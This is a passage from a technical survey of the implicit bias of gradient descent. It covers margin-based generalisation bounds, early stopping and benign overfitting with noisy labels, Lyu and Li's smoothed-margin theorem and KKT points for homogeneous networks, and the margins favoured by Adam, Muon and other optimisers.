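For losses with polynomial tails, which decay as q^(−α) for large q, the same method gives its best bound when training stops early, at T = n. For fixed γ, this bound is of order n^(−α/(α+2)). In the limit of infinite training, the worst-case margin on such losses shrinks as n grows, and the standard margin bound gives n^(−(α−1)/(α+1)). With α = 1, the bound for the limit is vacuous, while the bound at T = n is of order n^(−1/3). Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that the limiting classifier is worse,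 but it does show that analysing only the limit can miss a guarantee that holds earlier in training.

A year later, *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023) showed that stability was unnecessary too. Low training loss and a small weight norm are enough, given a uniform convergence theorem whose rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n when the training loss is near zero. This yields essentially the same rates for any smooth, convex, decreasing loss that tends to zero. The proof allows a constant as large as 10⁵, so the theorem describes how the loss scales but doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a data set of ordinary size.

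They also proved matching lower bounds for each rate of decay. The main construction includes a rare example that appears with probability 1/n and is often missing from the training set. When it is missing, the trained classifier gets it wrong by an amount proportional to the norm of w, about (ln T)/γ. The loss in the construction grows quadratically on mistakes, so this example contributes about ln²T/(γ²n) to the expected loss. The logistic loss grows only linearly, so the same construction would give (ln T)/(γn), and the exact rate for logistic regression seems to remain open.

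### The direction early in training

None of these arguments tracks the direction of w, which in simulations often moves towards the max-margin direction much sooner than the limiting rate suggests. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) analysed this early phase for small fixed step sizes, measuring alignment by the cosine of the angle between w and the max-margin direction. Bao proved that the cosine at first grows at least like ln ln t, and gave an upper bound of the same form on its growth. The guarantee stops once the cosine reaches about γ, or √γ on favourable data. For γ = 0.1, the angles are 84 and 72 degrees, so the guaranteed alignment is weak.

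In Bao's explicit formula, the coefficient of the ln ln t term is at most γ³/2. With γ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an increase of just 0.01 in the cosine only after a time greater than e^10,000,000. The theorem therefore describes the shape of the early curve but does not explain its speed in the simulations. It also gives no bound on test error, because a direction 72 degrees from the max-margin direction may misclassify much of the training set. Shamir's argument is more useful for generalisation because it directly controls the margins of individual examples.

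### Separable data with noisy labels

All the bounds above assume that some classifier makes no mistakes on the entire distribution. With noisy labels there is no such classifier, but the training set may still be separable. If the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels. A max-margin classifier then exists, and gradient descent approaches it, fitting the wrong labels along with the right ones.

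A classifier can sometimes fit noisy training labels exactly while its test error still approaches the best possible as n and d grow. This is called benign overfitting. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) studies it for inputs of the form x = (u, v), where u has a fixed number of coordinates and almost any distribution, and v has so many coordinates that its values on different training examples are nearly orthogonal.

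Split the weight vector into (a, b) in the same way. The max-margin classifier minimises ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² subject to yᵢ(a·uᵢ + b·vᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. For a given a, example i falls short of this by

sᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ a·uᵢ),

and b has to make up the difference. If the vᵢ are exactly orthogonal, b can do this for each example separately, at a cost of sᵢ²/‖vᵢ‖² in squared norm. So a minimises

‖a‖² + Σ sᵢ²/‖vᵢ‖².

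As n grows, the sum outweighs ‖a‖², and a approaches the minimiser of an expected weighted squared hinge loss on u alone. The classifier memorises the wrong labels through b, but on a new example v is nearly orthogonal to all the training vᵢ, so b contributes almost nothing and the prediction is the sign of a·u.

For example, suppose u is a single number equal to the correct label, v has length 1, and noise flips 10% of the labels. A correctly labelled example falls short by 1 − a and a flipped one by 1 + a, so for large n, a minimises 0.9(1 − a)² + 0.1(1 + a)², which gives a = 0.8. Since a is positive, the sign of a·u is always the correct label, so the test error against noisy labels is 10%, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

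Margin theory does not explain this success. In the example, ‖b‖² is n(0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8²) = 0.36n, so the normalised margin is about 1.7/√n, the same order as for completely random labels. The inputs have length √2, so the main term of the simple margin bound, 2R/(γ√n), is about 1.7 for every n. This exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous even though the classifier has optimal test error. Some failure of this kind was unavoidable, because a classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly has zero training error but still makes errors on test data, however large n is.

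The general result needs strong conditions. The lengths ‖vᵢ‖ must stay between fixed positive limits, and n times the spectral norm of the matrix of inner products vᵢ·vⱼ, for i ≠ j, must go to zero. If v has a uniformly random direction, this requires d to grow faster than n³. The squared hinge loss must also lead to a good classifier on u, which it doesn't for every distribution. When the correct labels are linearly separable, Shamir found that almost any distribution of u tolerates some positive rate of label noise, and that certain symmetric mixtures tolerate any rate below one half. Linear regression needs stricter conditions in the same setting, because the predicted value must be right as well as its sign. Related results exist for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU activations.

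### When stopping early is better

Wu and colleagues examined a setting in which fitting the noise does more damage. Inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and a true weight vector w* determines the label probabilities:

Pr(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y w*·x)).

If the variance of w*·x stays below a constant, even the best classifier has an error rate well above zero, but the training set is still separable if Σ has rank at least n.

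Suppose we stop gradient descent at the first step where its training loss is no higher than that of w*. The analysis uses an inequality that holds for any comparison vector u, at every step t and for small enough η:

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L̄(w(t)) ≤ L̄(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt),

where L̄ is now the average logistic loss. Set u = w*. One step before stopping, the training loss is still above L̄(w*), so w lies within ‖w*‖ of w* and has length at most 2‖w*‖. This is the norm estimate from Shamir's 2020 proof, now without any assumption of a margin. The stopped classifier has a training loss at least as low as that of w* and belongs to a class of low complexity, so its expected loss on new data must be close to that of w*. If w* has infinite length, a truncated version can replace it.

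Wu and colleagues proved that for every problem of this type, the logistic loss of the stopped classifier on new data approaches the minimum as n grows. The classifier is therefore consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches the best possible. It is also calibrated, meaning that the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) it assigns to the label +1 approaches the true probability. When the i-th eigenvalue of Σ falls like i⁻² and the coordinates of w* shrink fast enough, the excess loss is at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The stopping rule requires knowing w*, so these guarantees are for perfectly tuned stopping rather than a usable algorithm.

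If gradient descent is never stopped, the logistic loss on new data grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. As the norm of w increases, the classifier's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, while the true ones lie in between. This problem concerns only the scale of w, so rescaling the final classifier might fix it.

For a broad class of problems, rescaling does not help. Suppose the signal involves only k directions of Σ, the noise level is constant, n is at least of order k ln k, and the rank of Σ is of order n ln n. Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with zero training error has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times

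1/√(ln n · ln(1/δ)).

Because the bound falls this slowly, the number of examples must grow exponentially as the target excess error shrinks. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples under weak conditions, such as a finite ‖w*‖. The bound applies to every classifier that fits the training data perfectly, including the max-margin classifier. For the max-margin classifier, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error stays above a constant, especially when the eigenvalues of Σ decay quickly.

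The lower bound is compatible with benign overfitting because the two results apply to different numbers of dimensions. In the small example above, the memorised noise disturbs the prediction on a new input by about 0.6√(n/d). This is negligible if d is larger than n³, but if d is n ln n, it shrinks only like 1/√(ln n). With Gaussian inputs, many examples lie near the true boundary, where a small disturbance can change the prediction.

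A simulation with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000 shows the effect along a single run. The eigenvalues of Σ are i⁻², and w* has weight 1 on the first 100 coordinates and 0 on the rest. If gradient descent is stopped at a suitable point, both the logistic loss and the error rate on new data are close to their best values. Both get worse as it begins to fit every training label. In the CIFAR10 run that Soudry and colleagues reported, however, the validation loss rose while the error rate continued to fall slightly. Training longer can therefore lower or raise the error rate, depending partly on the amount of label noise.

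Early stopping behaves much like an explicit penalty on the norm. Wu and colleagues compared w(t) with the minimiser of L̄(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ηt). At every step the two vectors are within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. On separable data both directions converge to the max-margin direction. If the support vectors also span all the training inputs, the penalty strength can be chosen at each step, possibly differently from 1/(2ηt), so that the distance between the vectors goes to zero. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit for every choice of strength, as it does for two positive examples at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂) with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1.

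### How the norm determines the fit to noise

Benign overfitting depends on spreading the noise thinly over many directions, and minimising the Euclidean norm favours this because it penalises large individual weights. Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, analysed a boosting method for regression that converges to the perfect fit of smallest L1 norm. This fit instead puts all the noise into at most n of the p features, where n is the number of examples. When the targets are pure noise and the features are independent Gaussians, its excess error is of order 1/ln(p/n), compared with n/p for the fit of smallest Euclidean norm. With a thousand features per example, these expressions are 0.14 and 0.001. Stopping the boosting early avoids the problem under suitable conditions. The result is for squared loss, so it applies to classification only by analogy.

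For classifiers whose weights form a matrix, the choice of norm can help or hurt. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon, sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 and keeps its singular directions. It maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) models each input as a matrix yS + λuvᵀ. The signal S is common to all examples. The second term differs between examples and carries no information about the label, so a classifier can use it to memorise wrong labels. In one version of the model all examples share the same v, and in the other each has its own random v.

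The simulation used 100 training examples, a signal of rank 1 and size 1, λ = 125, noise directions in 100,000 dimensions, and a 45% chance of flipping each label. Both algorithms fitted all the training labels after one step. With a shared v, spectral gradient descent went on to classify new examples almost perfectly, while ordinary gradient descent stayed near chance. With separate v, ordinary gradient descent did much better than spectral gradient descent.

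We can reproduce this reversal by comparing how strongly the signal and the memorised noise affect a new example. For ordinary gradient descent, the signal contributes about 0.0006 in both versions, by the calculation for orthogonal parts above. A new noise term overlaps with the memorised ones by about 0.03 when v is shared, but only 0.0001 when both u and v are new. For spectral gradient descent, the limiting formulas of Braun and colleagues give a signal of 1 and interference of 0.4 with a shared v, and a signal of 0.003 and interference of 0.0125 with separate v. The table shows the ratio of signal to interference and the approximate test error, which we calculate by treating the interference as Gaussian.

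| Noise terms | Gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared v | 0.02 (49% error) | 2.5 (0.6% error) |
| Separate v | 6.4 (almost no error) | 0.25 (40% error) |

With a shared v, any combination of the noise terms has rank 1, so equalising the singular values limits the noise to a single direction of the same strength as the signal. With separate v, the noise occupies about 100 directions, each at full strength, and little of the signal remains. If the noise terms are exactly orthogonal, the signal disappears from the limiting direction. Small random overlaps restore a little of it, enough for the test error to fall exponentially in n under the theorem's conditions.

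Knowing which margin the algorithm maximises is not enough to predict these outcomes, because the spectral max-margin problem can have several solutions with different amounts of signal. Braun and colleagues had to follow the training dynamics to find which one the algorithm selects. They also proved that after a single spectral step the classifier can fit all the corrupted labels and still generalise well, whereas further training leads to a direction with a much higher test error.

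## The margin that training increases in a neural network

The argument for linear classifiers relied on the margin problem being convex. In a neural network the parameters multiply one another, so the problem is no longer convex, and the formula w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) has no direct counterpart. Lyu and Li found a weaker result: once a homogeneous network has fitted its training data, gradient flow never lowers a smoothed version of its normalised margin, and the parameters approach directions in which the margin is stationary.

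In this section, qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is the label of training example i times the network's output on that example, and ℒ = Σ exp(−qᵢ) is the total training loss. L is again the order of homogeneity.

### The theorem

Lyu and Li make four assumptions:

1. The network is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
2. Its output varies regularly enough with the parameters for the chain rule to hold along the path of training. Almost every network in use meets this condition, including ReLU networks with their kinks.
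3. The loss has an exponential tail. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, and so does exp(−q³).
4. At some time t₀, the total loss is below the perfect-fit threshold from the background section (1 for the exponential loss).

The theorem does not depend on the width of the network, its initialisation or the distribution of the data. But it covers only training after t₀, and a separate argument is needed to show that training reaches that point.

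The smoothed margin replaces the smallest qᵢ with ln(1/ℒ):

γ̃ = ln(1/ℒ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ.

The loss is at least exp(−min qᵢ), its largest term, and at most n times that term. The smoothed margin γ̃ is therefore never above the normalised margin, and is below it by at most (ln n)/‖θ‖ᴸ. Under gradient flow, γ̃ never decreases after t₀, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of θ is changing. The loss tends to zero and the norm ‖θ‖ to infinity, so the gap between the two margins tends to zero.

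The two-neuron ReLU network from the background section has q₁ = 2, q₂ = 1 and squared norm 4. Its total loss is e⁻² + e⁻¹ = 0.50, which is below 1, so the theorem applies from this point on. The normalised margin is 0.25 and the smoothed margin is 0.69/4 = 0.17. Later in training, the normalised margin may decrease for a while, but it cannot fall below 0.17.

The same reasoning applies to any network. At every time after t₀, the normalised margin is at least γ̃(t₀), so we can bound test error without taking training to its limit. The theorem does not determine how γ̃(t₀) compares with the largest attainable margin. If the loss has only just fallen below the threshold at t₀, γ̃(t₀) is close to zero.

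### Why turning raises the smoothed margin

The parameters θ have norm r = ‖θ‖ and move at speed v, with an angle φ between their velocity and θ. The radial part of the velocity, v cos φ, changes r, and the tangential part, v sin φ, changes the direction of θ. For the exponential loss, the proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast r grows.

1. Gradient flow moves straight down the gradient, so ℒ falls at rate v².
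2. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = cᴸqᵢ(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ. The velocity is Σ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, so its inner product with θ is r v cos φ = L Σ exp(−qᵢ) qᵢ.
3. No single term of the loss exceeds the whole, so every qᵢ is at least ln(1/ℒ). Hence r v cos φ ≥ L ℒ ln(1/ℒ). The right-hand side is positive after t₀, so the norm is growing.
4. The logarithm of γ̃ is ln ln(1/ℒ) − L ln r. By the first and third steps, ln ln(1/ℒ) grows at a rate of at least Lv/(r cos φ), while L ln r grows at the rate (Lv cos φ)/r.

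Subtracting one rate from the other gives

d(ln γ̃)/dt ≥ L tan²φ · d(ln r)/dt.

If the velocity of a four-layer network is at 45 degrees to θ, every 1% increase in the norm comes with an increase of about 4% in the smoothed margin. When the velocity is parallel to θ, training only scales the network up, and the guaranteed increase is zero.

### KKT points

The theorem also describes where the direction can end up. As in the linear case, we can look for the largest normalised margin by minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example. A KKT point of this problem is a parameter vector θ that satisfies the constraints and for which there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

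θ = Σ λᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ), and λᵢ > 0 only where qᵢ = 1.

At a kink of the ReLU, where the gradient does not exist, any weighted average of the gradients on either side may take its place. Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖, rescaled to margin 1, is a KKT point. (A limit point is a direction to which training comes arbitrarily close at arbitrarily late times.)

The reason is that the smoothed margin γ̃ cannot exceed the largest attainable normalised margin, while ln r grows without limit. The inequality for γ̃ therefore implies that tan φ becomes arbitrarily small at some late times. At those times the velocity Σ exp(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ is almost parallel to θ, so θ is nearly a combination of the gradients ∇qᵢ with positive coefficients. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin contribute to this combination, as for linear classifiers.

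We can solve the KKT conditions by hand for the two-neuron network, whose training examples are (3, 1) with label +1 and (1, 2) with label −1. At the KKT point, w₁ has direction (2, −1) and w₂ has direction (−1, 3), so each neuron responds to one example and is at its kink on the other. The coefficients are λ₁ = 0.447 and λ₂ = 0.632. By Euler's identity, the squared norm is L Σ λᵢ = 2.16, so the normalised margin is 1/2.16 = 0.46. This is the only KKT point, up to swapping the neurons. Gradient flow from our starting network must therefore raise the normalised margin from 0.25 to its maximum of 0.46. Larger problems can have many KKT points, some of which do not maximise the margin.

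For a linear classifier, ∇qᵢ is the input times its label, and the conditions become those of the support vector machine. Lyu and Li note that, for a network that is smooth in its parameters, the limiting direction is the exact max-margin classifier for the kernel formed by the parameter gradients at that limit. The linear margin bounds still don't apply, because they assume that the features were fixed independently of the training data, and here training determines them.

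The finite-time version of the result is weak. To guarantee a KKT point up to an error ε, Lyu and Li need ln r to grow by an amount of order 1/ε². If the smoothed margin of a four-layer network can at most double from now on, the inequality guarantees an angle φ below 10 degrees only by the time the norm has grown about 260-fold. By then ln(1/ℒ), which equals γ̃r⁴, would be nearly five billion times its present value. Networks may approach KKT points much faster, but the proof does not show that they do.

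### Growth rates and the MNIST experiment

After t₀ the loss and the norm follow

ℒ ≈ 1/(t (ln t)^(2 − 2/L)) and ‖θ‖ ≈ (ln t)^(1/L),

up to constant factors. With L = 1 these are the rates for linear classifiers. In a four-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles ln t but raises the norm by only 19%. The unnormalised margin grows like ‖θ‖ᴸ, so it still doubles.

These rates also determine how close the smoothed margin is to the normalised margin. The relative gap is at most ln n/ln(1/ℒ). For 60,000 training examples, this bound guarantees a gap below 10% only once the total loss is below about 10⁻⁴⁸.

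For gradient descent with discrete steps, the theorem requires a network that is twice continuously differentiable away from zero. This excludes ReLU but allows activations such as x². The step size must stay below a limit that depends on the loss, and it can grow roughly in proportion to 1/ℒ as training proceeds.

Lyu and Li used such growing steps in an experiment on MNIST. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 100 images and no momentum. One version kept only the first layer's biases, which do not affect homogeneity. With a constant step size of 0.01, this network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Its normalised margin then rose slowly, reaching about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. With a step size inversely proportional to the current loss, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ in the same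 number of epochs, more than six times as much. The loss was then about 10⁻⁸⁸², far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they had to rewrite the calculation. The margin also rose in the version with all its biases and in a larger VGG network on CIFAR10.

These figures divide the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of by ‖θ‖ᴸ. The two choices are closely related under gradient flow. The output is homogeneous of order 1 in each layer's weights, so by Euler's identity the squared norms of all the layers grow at the same rate and their ratios tend to 1. Once the layers are balanced, ‖θ‖ᴸ is L^(L/2) times the product of the layer norms, which is a factor of 16 for four layers. Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin does not decrease with the product in its denominator either. This version is more convenient for bounds that treat each layer's weight matrix separately.

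In the run with growing steps, most of the increase in the unnormalised margin came from a change in the direction of the weights. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, ln(1/loss), which roughly measures the unnormalised margin, rose 88-fold, from 23 to 2,030. The normalised margin rose about 21-fold, from 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.18 × 10⁻³, so larger weights account for only a factor of about 4.

Test accuracy, however, slipped from 99.3% to 99.1%. A bound inversely proportional to the normalised margin would have become 21 times smaller, so such a bound does not track the actual error for this network. Lyu and Li also found that longer training made the network more resistant to small adversarial changes in the images. This fits the theory better, because the normalised margin divided by the network's sensitivity to its input is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

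### Whether the direction settles

A sequence of directions can have limit points without converging. When the norm r grows by a small fraction, the direction turns by tan φ times that fraction. The bound on the smoothed margin keeps the integral of tan²φ over ln r finite, but the length of the direction's path is the integral of tan φ, which can still be infinite, for example when tan φ = 1/ln r.

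Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the parameters never converges under gradient flow. They based it on the "Mexican hat", a standard counterexample in optimisation with a groove that spirals outwards. Gradient flow follows the groove, so the direction keeps circling forever.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled out such behaviour for practical homogeneous networks. It assumes that the network's output is "definable", a technical condition that excludes endless oscillation. Any function built from polynomials, exponentials, maxima and ReLUs in finitely many operations satisfies this condition. If the loss also meets Lyu and Li's threshold, the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges.

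The proof relates the length of the remaining path to the margin still to be gained. Let γ̃ be the smoothed margin and a its limit. Ji and Telgarsky show that, for some increasing function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0, the distance the direction travels late in training is at most a constant times the drop in Ψ(a − γ̃). Since Ψ(a − γ̃) is finite and cannot fall below zero, the remaining path has finite length. The proof shows that Ψ exists but does not compute it, so it gives no rate of convergence.

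*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) states the combined theorem that, for two-layer ReLU networks, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point once the average loss is below 1/n.

Convergence adds little to a bound on test error, because margin bounds need only a lower bound on the margin, and the monotone growth of γ̃ already provides one. Convergence does imply that the normalised output on every input has a limit, so the test error also converges unless the limiting network outputs exactly zero on a non-negligible share of inputs.

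If the network's gradients are locally Lipschitz, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) prove that φ tends to zero along the whole path, not just at selected times. This has a consequence for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without any activation function. The product of the matrices converges to the direction of the ordinary linear max-margin classifier, even though the margin problem is not convex in the separate matrices. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) had already shown this convergence. Each normalised matrix approaches rank 1 and aligns with its neighbours. The bounds for linear classifiers therefore apply to the limit without change. The 2020 paper removed several assumptions about the data and the training path from earlier results of this kind.

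In the paper's experiments, the normalised margins of individual CIFAR10 images stabilised during long training by stochastic gradient descent. This happened in both a version of AlexNet without biases and a standard DenseNet. The theorem covers the AlexNet version but not the training method, and it does not cover the DenseNet. On synthetic data in the plane, the decision surface of a network with 10,000 neurons still changed visibly between the first perfect fit and the end of training.

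### Biases and residual connections

Most modern networks are not homogeneous. A bias in a later layer, or a residual connection that adds a block's input to its output, mixes terms that scale with different powers of the parameters. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theorem to networks that are nearly homogeneous. Such a network may violate Euler's identity, but for some integer M the error

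|θ·∇f(θ; x) − M f(θ; x)|

must grow no faster than ‖θ‖ to the power M − 1, one power less than the output itself. The output and its gradient must also grow no faster than ‖θ‖ᴹ and ‖θ‖ᴹ⁻¹ respectively.

For example, add an output bias c to a single neuron:

f(θ; x) = a max(0, w·x) + c.

The first term has order 2 and the bias has order 1. With M = 2, the error in Euler's identity is |c|, which is at most ‖θ‖, so the network qualifies. The smoothed margin needs a correction for this error. In general Cai and colleagues subtract a polynomial in ‖θ‖ of degree at most M − 1, and for this network the modified margin is

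(ln(1/ℒ) − ‖θ‖) / ‖θ‖².

For a non-homogeneous network, the margin increases under gradient flow once it is positive, that is, once the total loss is below exp(−‖θ‖). At ‖θ‖ = 10, the loss must be below 0.000045, whereas for a homogeneous network it only has to be below 1. Cai and colleagues show that scaling up the parameters always meets the stricter condition if the leading part of the network separates the data. Their only proof that training meets it without this scaling is for a particular two-layer residual network, trained from zero on linearly separable data that are symmetric about the origin.

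From that point on, the loss and norm follow the same rates as before, with M in place of L, and the direction converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for the network's homogenisation, which is the limit of f(sθ; x)/sᴹ as s goes to infinity. In our example, the homogenisation is a max(0, w·x), without the bias. The skip path of a simple residual block, x + W max(0, x), also drops out because the input term does not grow with W.

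The class includes networks with GELU or similar activations in place of ReLU, and the standard ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation. The theory does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, whose outputs stay bounded however large the parameters become, so it leaves out standard transformers. The results also hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size η, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss falls below a second threshold, proportional to 1/η, at some point during training.

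Rescaling the parameters now alters the predictions, so we can no longer reduce every network to unit norm and bound the complexity of that one class. The homogenisation can also be a poor description of the trained network, because the difference between the two, relative to ‖θ‖ᴹ, shrinks only like 1/‖θ‖, or (ln t)^(−1/M). An 18-layer ResNet without batch normalisation has M = 18, so going from a thousand steps to a million reduces this estimate by only 4%. A later bound therefore has to use the margin of the actual network, which the modified margin controls.

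### Other optimisers and other norms

Gradient descent increases the Euclidean margin because it measures the length of its steps in the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent to any norm. Of all steps of a given length in that norm, it takes the one that lowers the loss most to first order. Coordinate descent uses the L1 norm, and sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, uses the max-norm. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) proves a result for homogeneous networks trained by steepest flow, the continuous-time version of steepest descent. Once the total loss ℒ is below 1, steepest flow in any norm never lowers the smoothed margin ln(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖ᴸ measured in that norm.

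Their proof is shorter than the one above and doesn't use the split into radial and tangential parts. Let v now be the speed in the chosen norm. The loss falls at rate v², and the norm grows at a rate of at most v. The inner product of θ with the negative gradient is at most ‖θ‖v, by the definition of the dual norm, and at least Lℒ ln(1/ℒ), by Euler's identity. So ln ln(1/ℒ) grows at a rate of at least Lv/‖θ‖, and L ln‖θ‖ grows at most that fast.

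Every limit point of the direction is again a KKT point, now of the problem that minimises the chosen norm. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies KKT points in the same way for mirror flow, which changes the geometry of the updates by other means. In its minimisation problem, a different function of the parameters replaces the norm.

A large margin in one norm may guarantee only a small margin in another. The Euclidean norm of p parameters can be √p times their max-norm, so a normalised margin of γ in the max-norm guarantees a Euclidean margin of only γ/p^(L/2). For a two-layer network with 10,000 parameters, the guaranteed margin is 10,000 times smaller than γ. A generalisation bound for sign descent therefore has to use the max-norm margin.

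Adam and Muon resemble steepest descent but also average past gradients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) showed that this averaging makes no difference in the limit if the learning rate decays fast enough. Adam without its stability constant then converges to a KKT point of the margin maximisation problem for the max-norm, and Muon converges to one for the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices.

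Gronich and Vardi's assumptions are stronger than those for gradient flow. The network must have continuous gradients, which excludes ReLU unless the gradients of its outputs stabilise during training, and they apparently did not in the paper's ReLU experiments. For a network with L layers, the learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is 1/√t for two layers, but slowly enough for its sum to diverge. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction converges and that the limiting margin is positive, both of which have been proved for gradient flow. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's bias towards a particular margin depends on the learning-rate schedule, so the condition on the schedule may not be just an artefact of the proof.

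Practitioners often train the weight matrices with Muon and the remaining parameters with Adam. The relevant norm is then the larger of the max-norm of the Adam parameters and r times the largest spectral norm among the matrices, where r is the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing either learning rate changes which margin training increases, and a bound for such a network would also need to weight the spectral norm by r.

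Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to distinguish even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Muon produced the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum produced the largest max-norm margins. The pattern was the same for ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover.

If Adam keeps its stability constant, it should eventually favour the Euclidean margin, as it does for linear classifiers. Tsilivis and colleagues observed this when training on a pair of MNIST digits with the default constant of 10⁻⁸. The max-norm margin rose first, then fell while the Euclidean margin slowly increased. The second phase began only after the loss had dropped below 10⁻⁷, long after training and test accuracy had stopped changing. The max-norm therefore seems the better choice in a bound for Adam at typical training times.

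Tsilivis and colleagues also tested whether the margin gained after fitting affects test accuracy. They labelled Gaussian inputs with a small, sparse ReLU network and trained wider networks on these examples. Coordinate descent, whose L1 norm favours sparse solutions, produced the most runs with high test accuracy, but those runs did not always have the largest L1 margins. When they used gradient descent until the network fitted the data and then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy improved slightly at best and stayed well below that of full coordinate-descent runs. In this task, most of the benefit of coordinate descent came from the phase before t₀, which none of the margin theorems in this section describes.

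## Stationary points and what can be proved from them

Premise 1 requires a large margin, but gradient flow on a homogeneous network ends at a KKT point of the margin problem, where the margin can be far smaller than the same network could attain on the same data. Gronich and Vardi's theorem for Adam and Muon does not guarantee a large margin either. We can still measure the margin after training and use it in a bound, but we cannot guarantee before training that it will be large whenever the data allow it.

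One response is to look for settings in which the KKT points that training reaches are optimal. Another is to bound the test error directly from the KKT conditions, without relying on the margin.

### A KKT point with a small margin

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two ReLU neurons,

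f(θ; x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x),

and the training set has two examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose that at the start w₁ has a positive inner product with both inputs, w₂ has a negative one with both, and v₁ is positive.

1. The second neuron outputs zero on both examples, and its gradients are zero too. Neither w₂ nor v₂ ever moves.
2. The first neuron has to fit both examples alone. The example with the smaller output pulls harder, which keeps the first coordinate of w₁ bounded, while the second coordinate grows without limit. The direction of w₁ therefore tends to (0, 1).
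3. Gradient flow keeps v₁² − ‖w₁‖² constant, so v₁ and ‖w₁‖ become equal in the limit, relative to their size.

Rescaled to margin 1, the limit has w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and a second neuron equal to zero. Its squared norm is 8, so its normalised margin is 0.125. If each neuron instead fits one example, with w₁ along (1, ¼) and w₂ along (−1, ¼), a squared norm of 3.88 is enough to reach margin 1, and the normalised margin is 0.26.

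The KKT point is not even a local optimum. Setting w₁ = (0.05, 1.8), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−0.447, 0) and v₂ = 0.447 keeps both outputs at 1 but lowers the squared norm to 7.64. Smaller moves of the same kind also lower it, by an amount proportional to the square of the distance moved. The KKT conditions are first-order, so they do not rule the point out.

The margin that gradient flow reaches can be smaller than the best margin by an arbitrarily large factor. With inputs (1, h) and (−1, h), gradient flow reaches a normalised margin of h/2, while the best is √(1 + h²)/4. For h = 0.01 these are 0.005 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of 50.

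The counterexample still holds under small changes to the inputs, and Vardi and colleagues note that standard random initialisations produce the bad starting position with constant probability. We calculate this probability to be about 0.6% for weights with uniformly random directions and h = ¼, counting both assignments of the neurons to the two roles. In a wider network, the same argument would need every neuron to start either active on both inputs or inactive on both, which becomes exponentially less likely as the width grows. So the counterexample rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that wide networks usually end up with poor margins.

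### Architectures for which the limit is optimal

Vardi and colleagues determined what can be guaranteed about the limit of gradient flow for several architectures, once training has fitted the data. In the table, a diagonal network is one whose hidden neurons each receive a single input coordinate, and "none" means that the limit may not even be a local optimum.

| Network | No further condition | Every hidden neuron has non-zero weights | Every hidden neuron has non-zero input on every training example |
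|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | global | global | global |
| Two-layer linear, some weights missing, none shared | none | global | global |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU | none | none | local |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | none | none | none |
| Diagonal, three or more layers, linear or ReLU | none | none | none |

Vardi and colleagues showed that in fully connected linear networks, where the product of the layers tends to the max-margin direction, the parameters themselves are also optimal. In the limit all m layers have the same norm C, and their product has norm Cᵐ, the smallest that achieves margin 1. In any other network that achieves margin 1, the product of the layer norms must be at least Cᵐ, and for a given product the sum of the squared norms is smallest when all the norms are equal.

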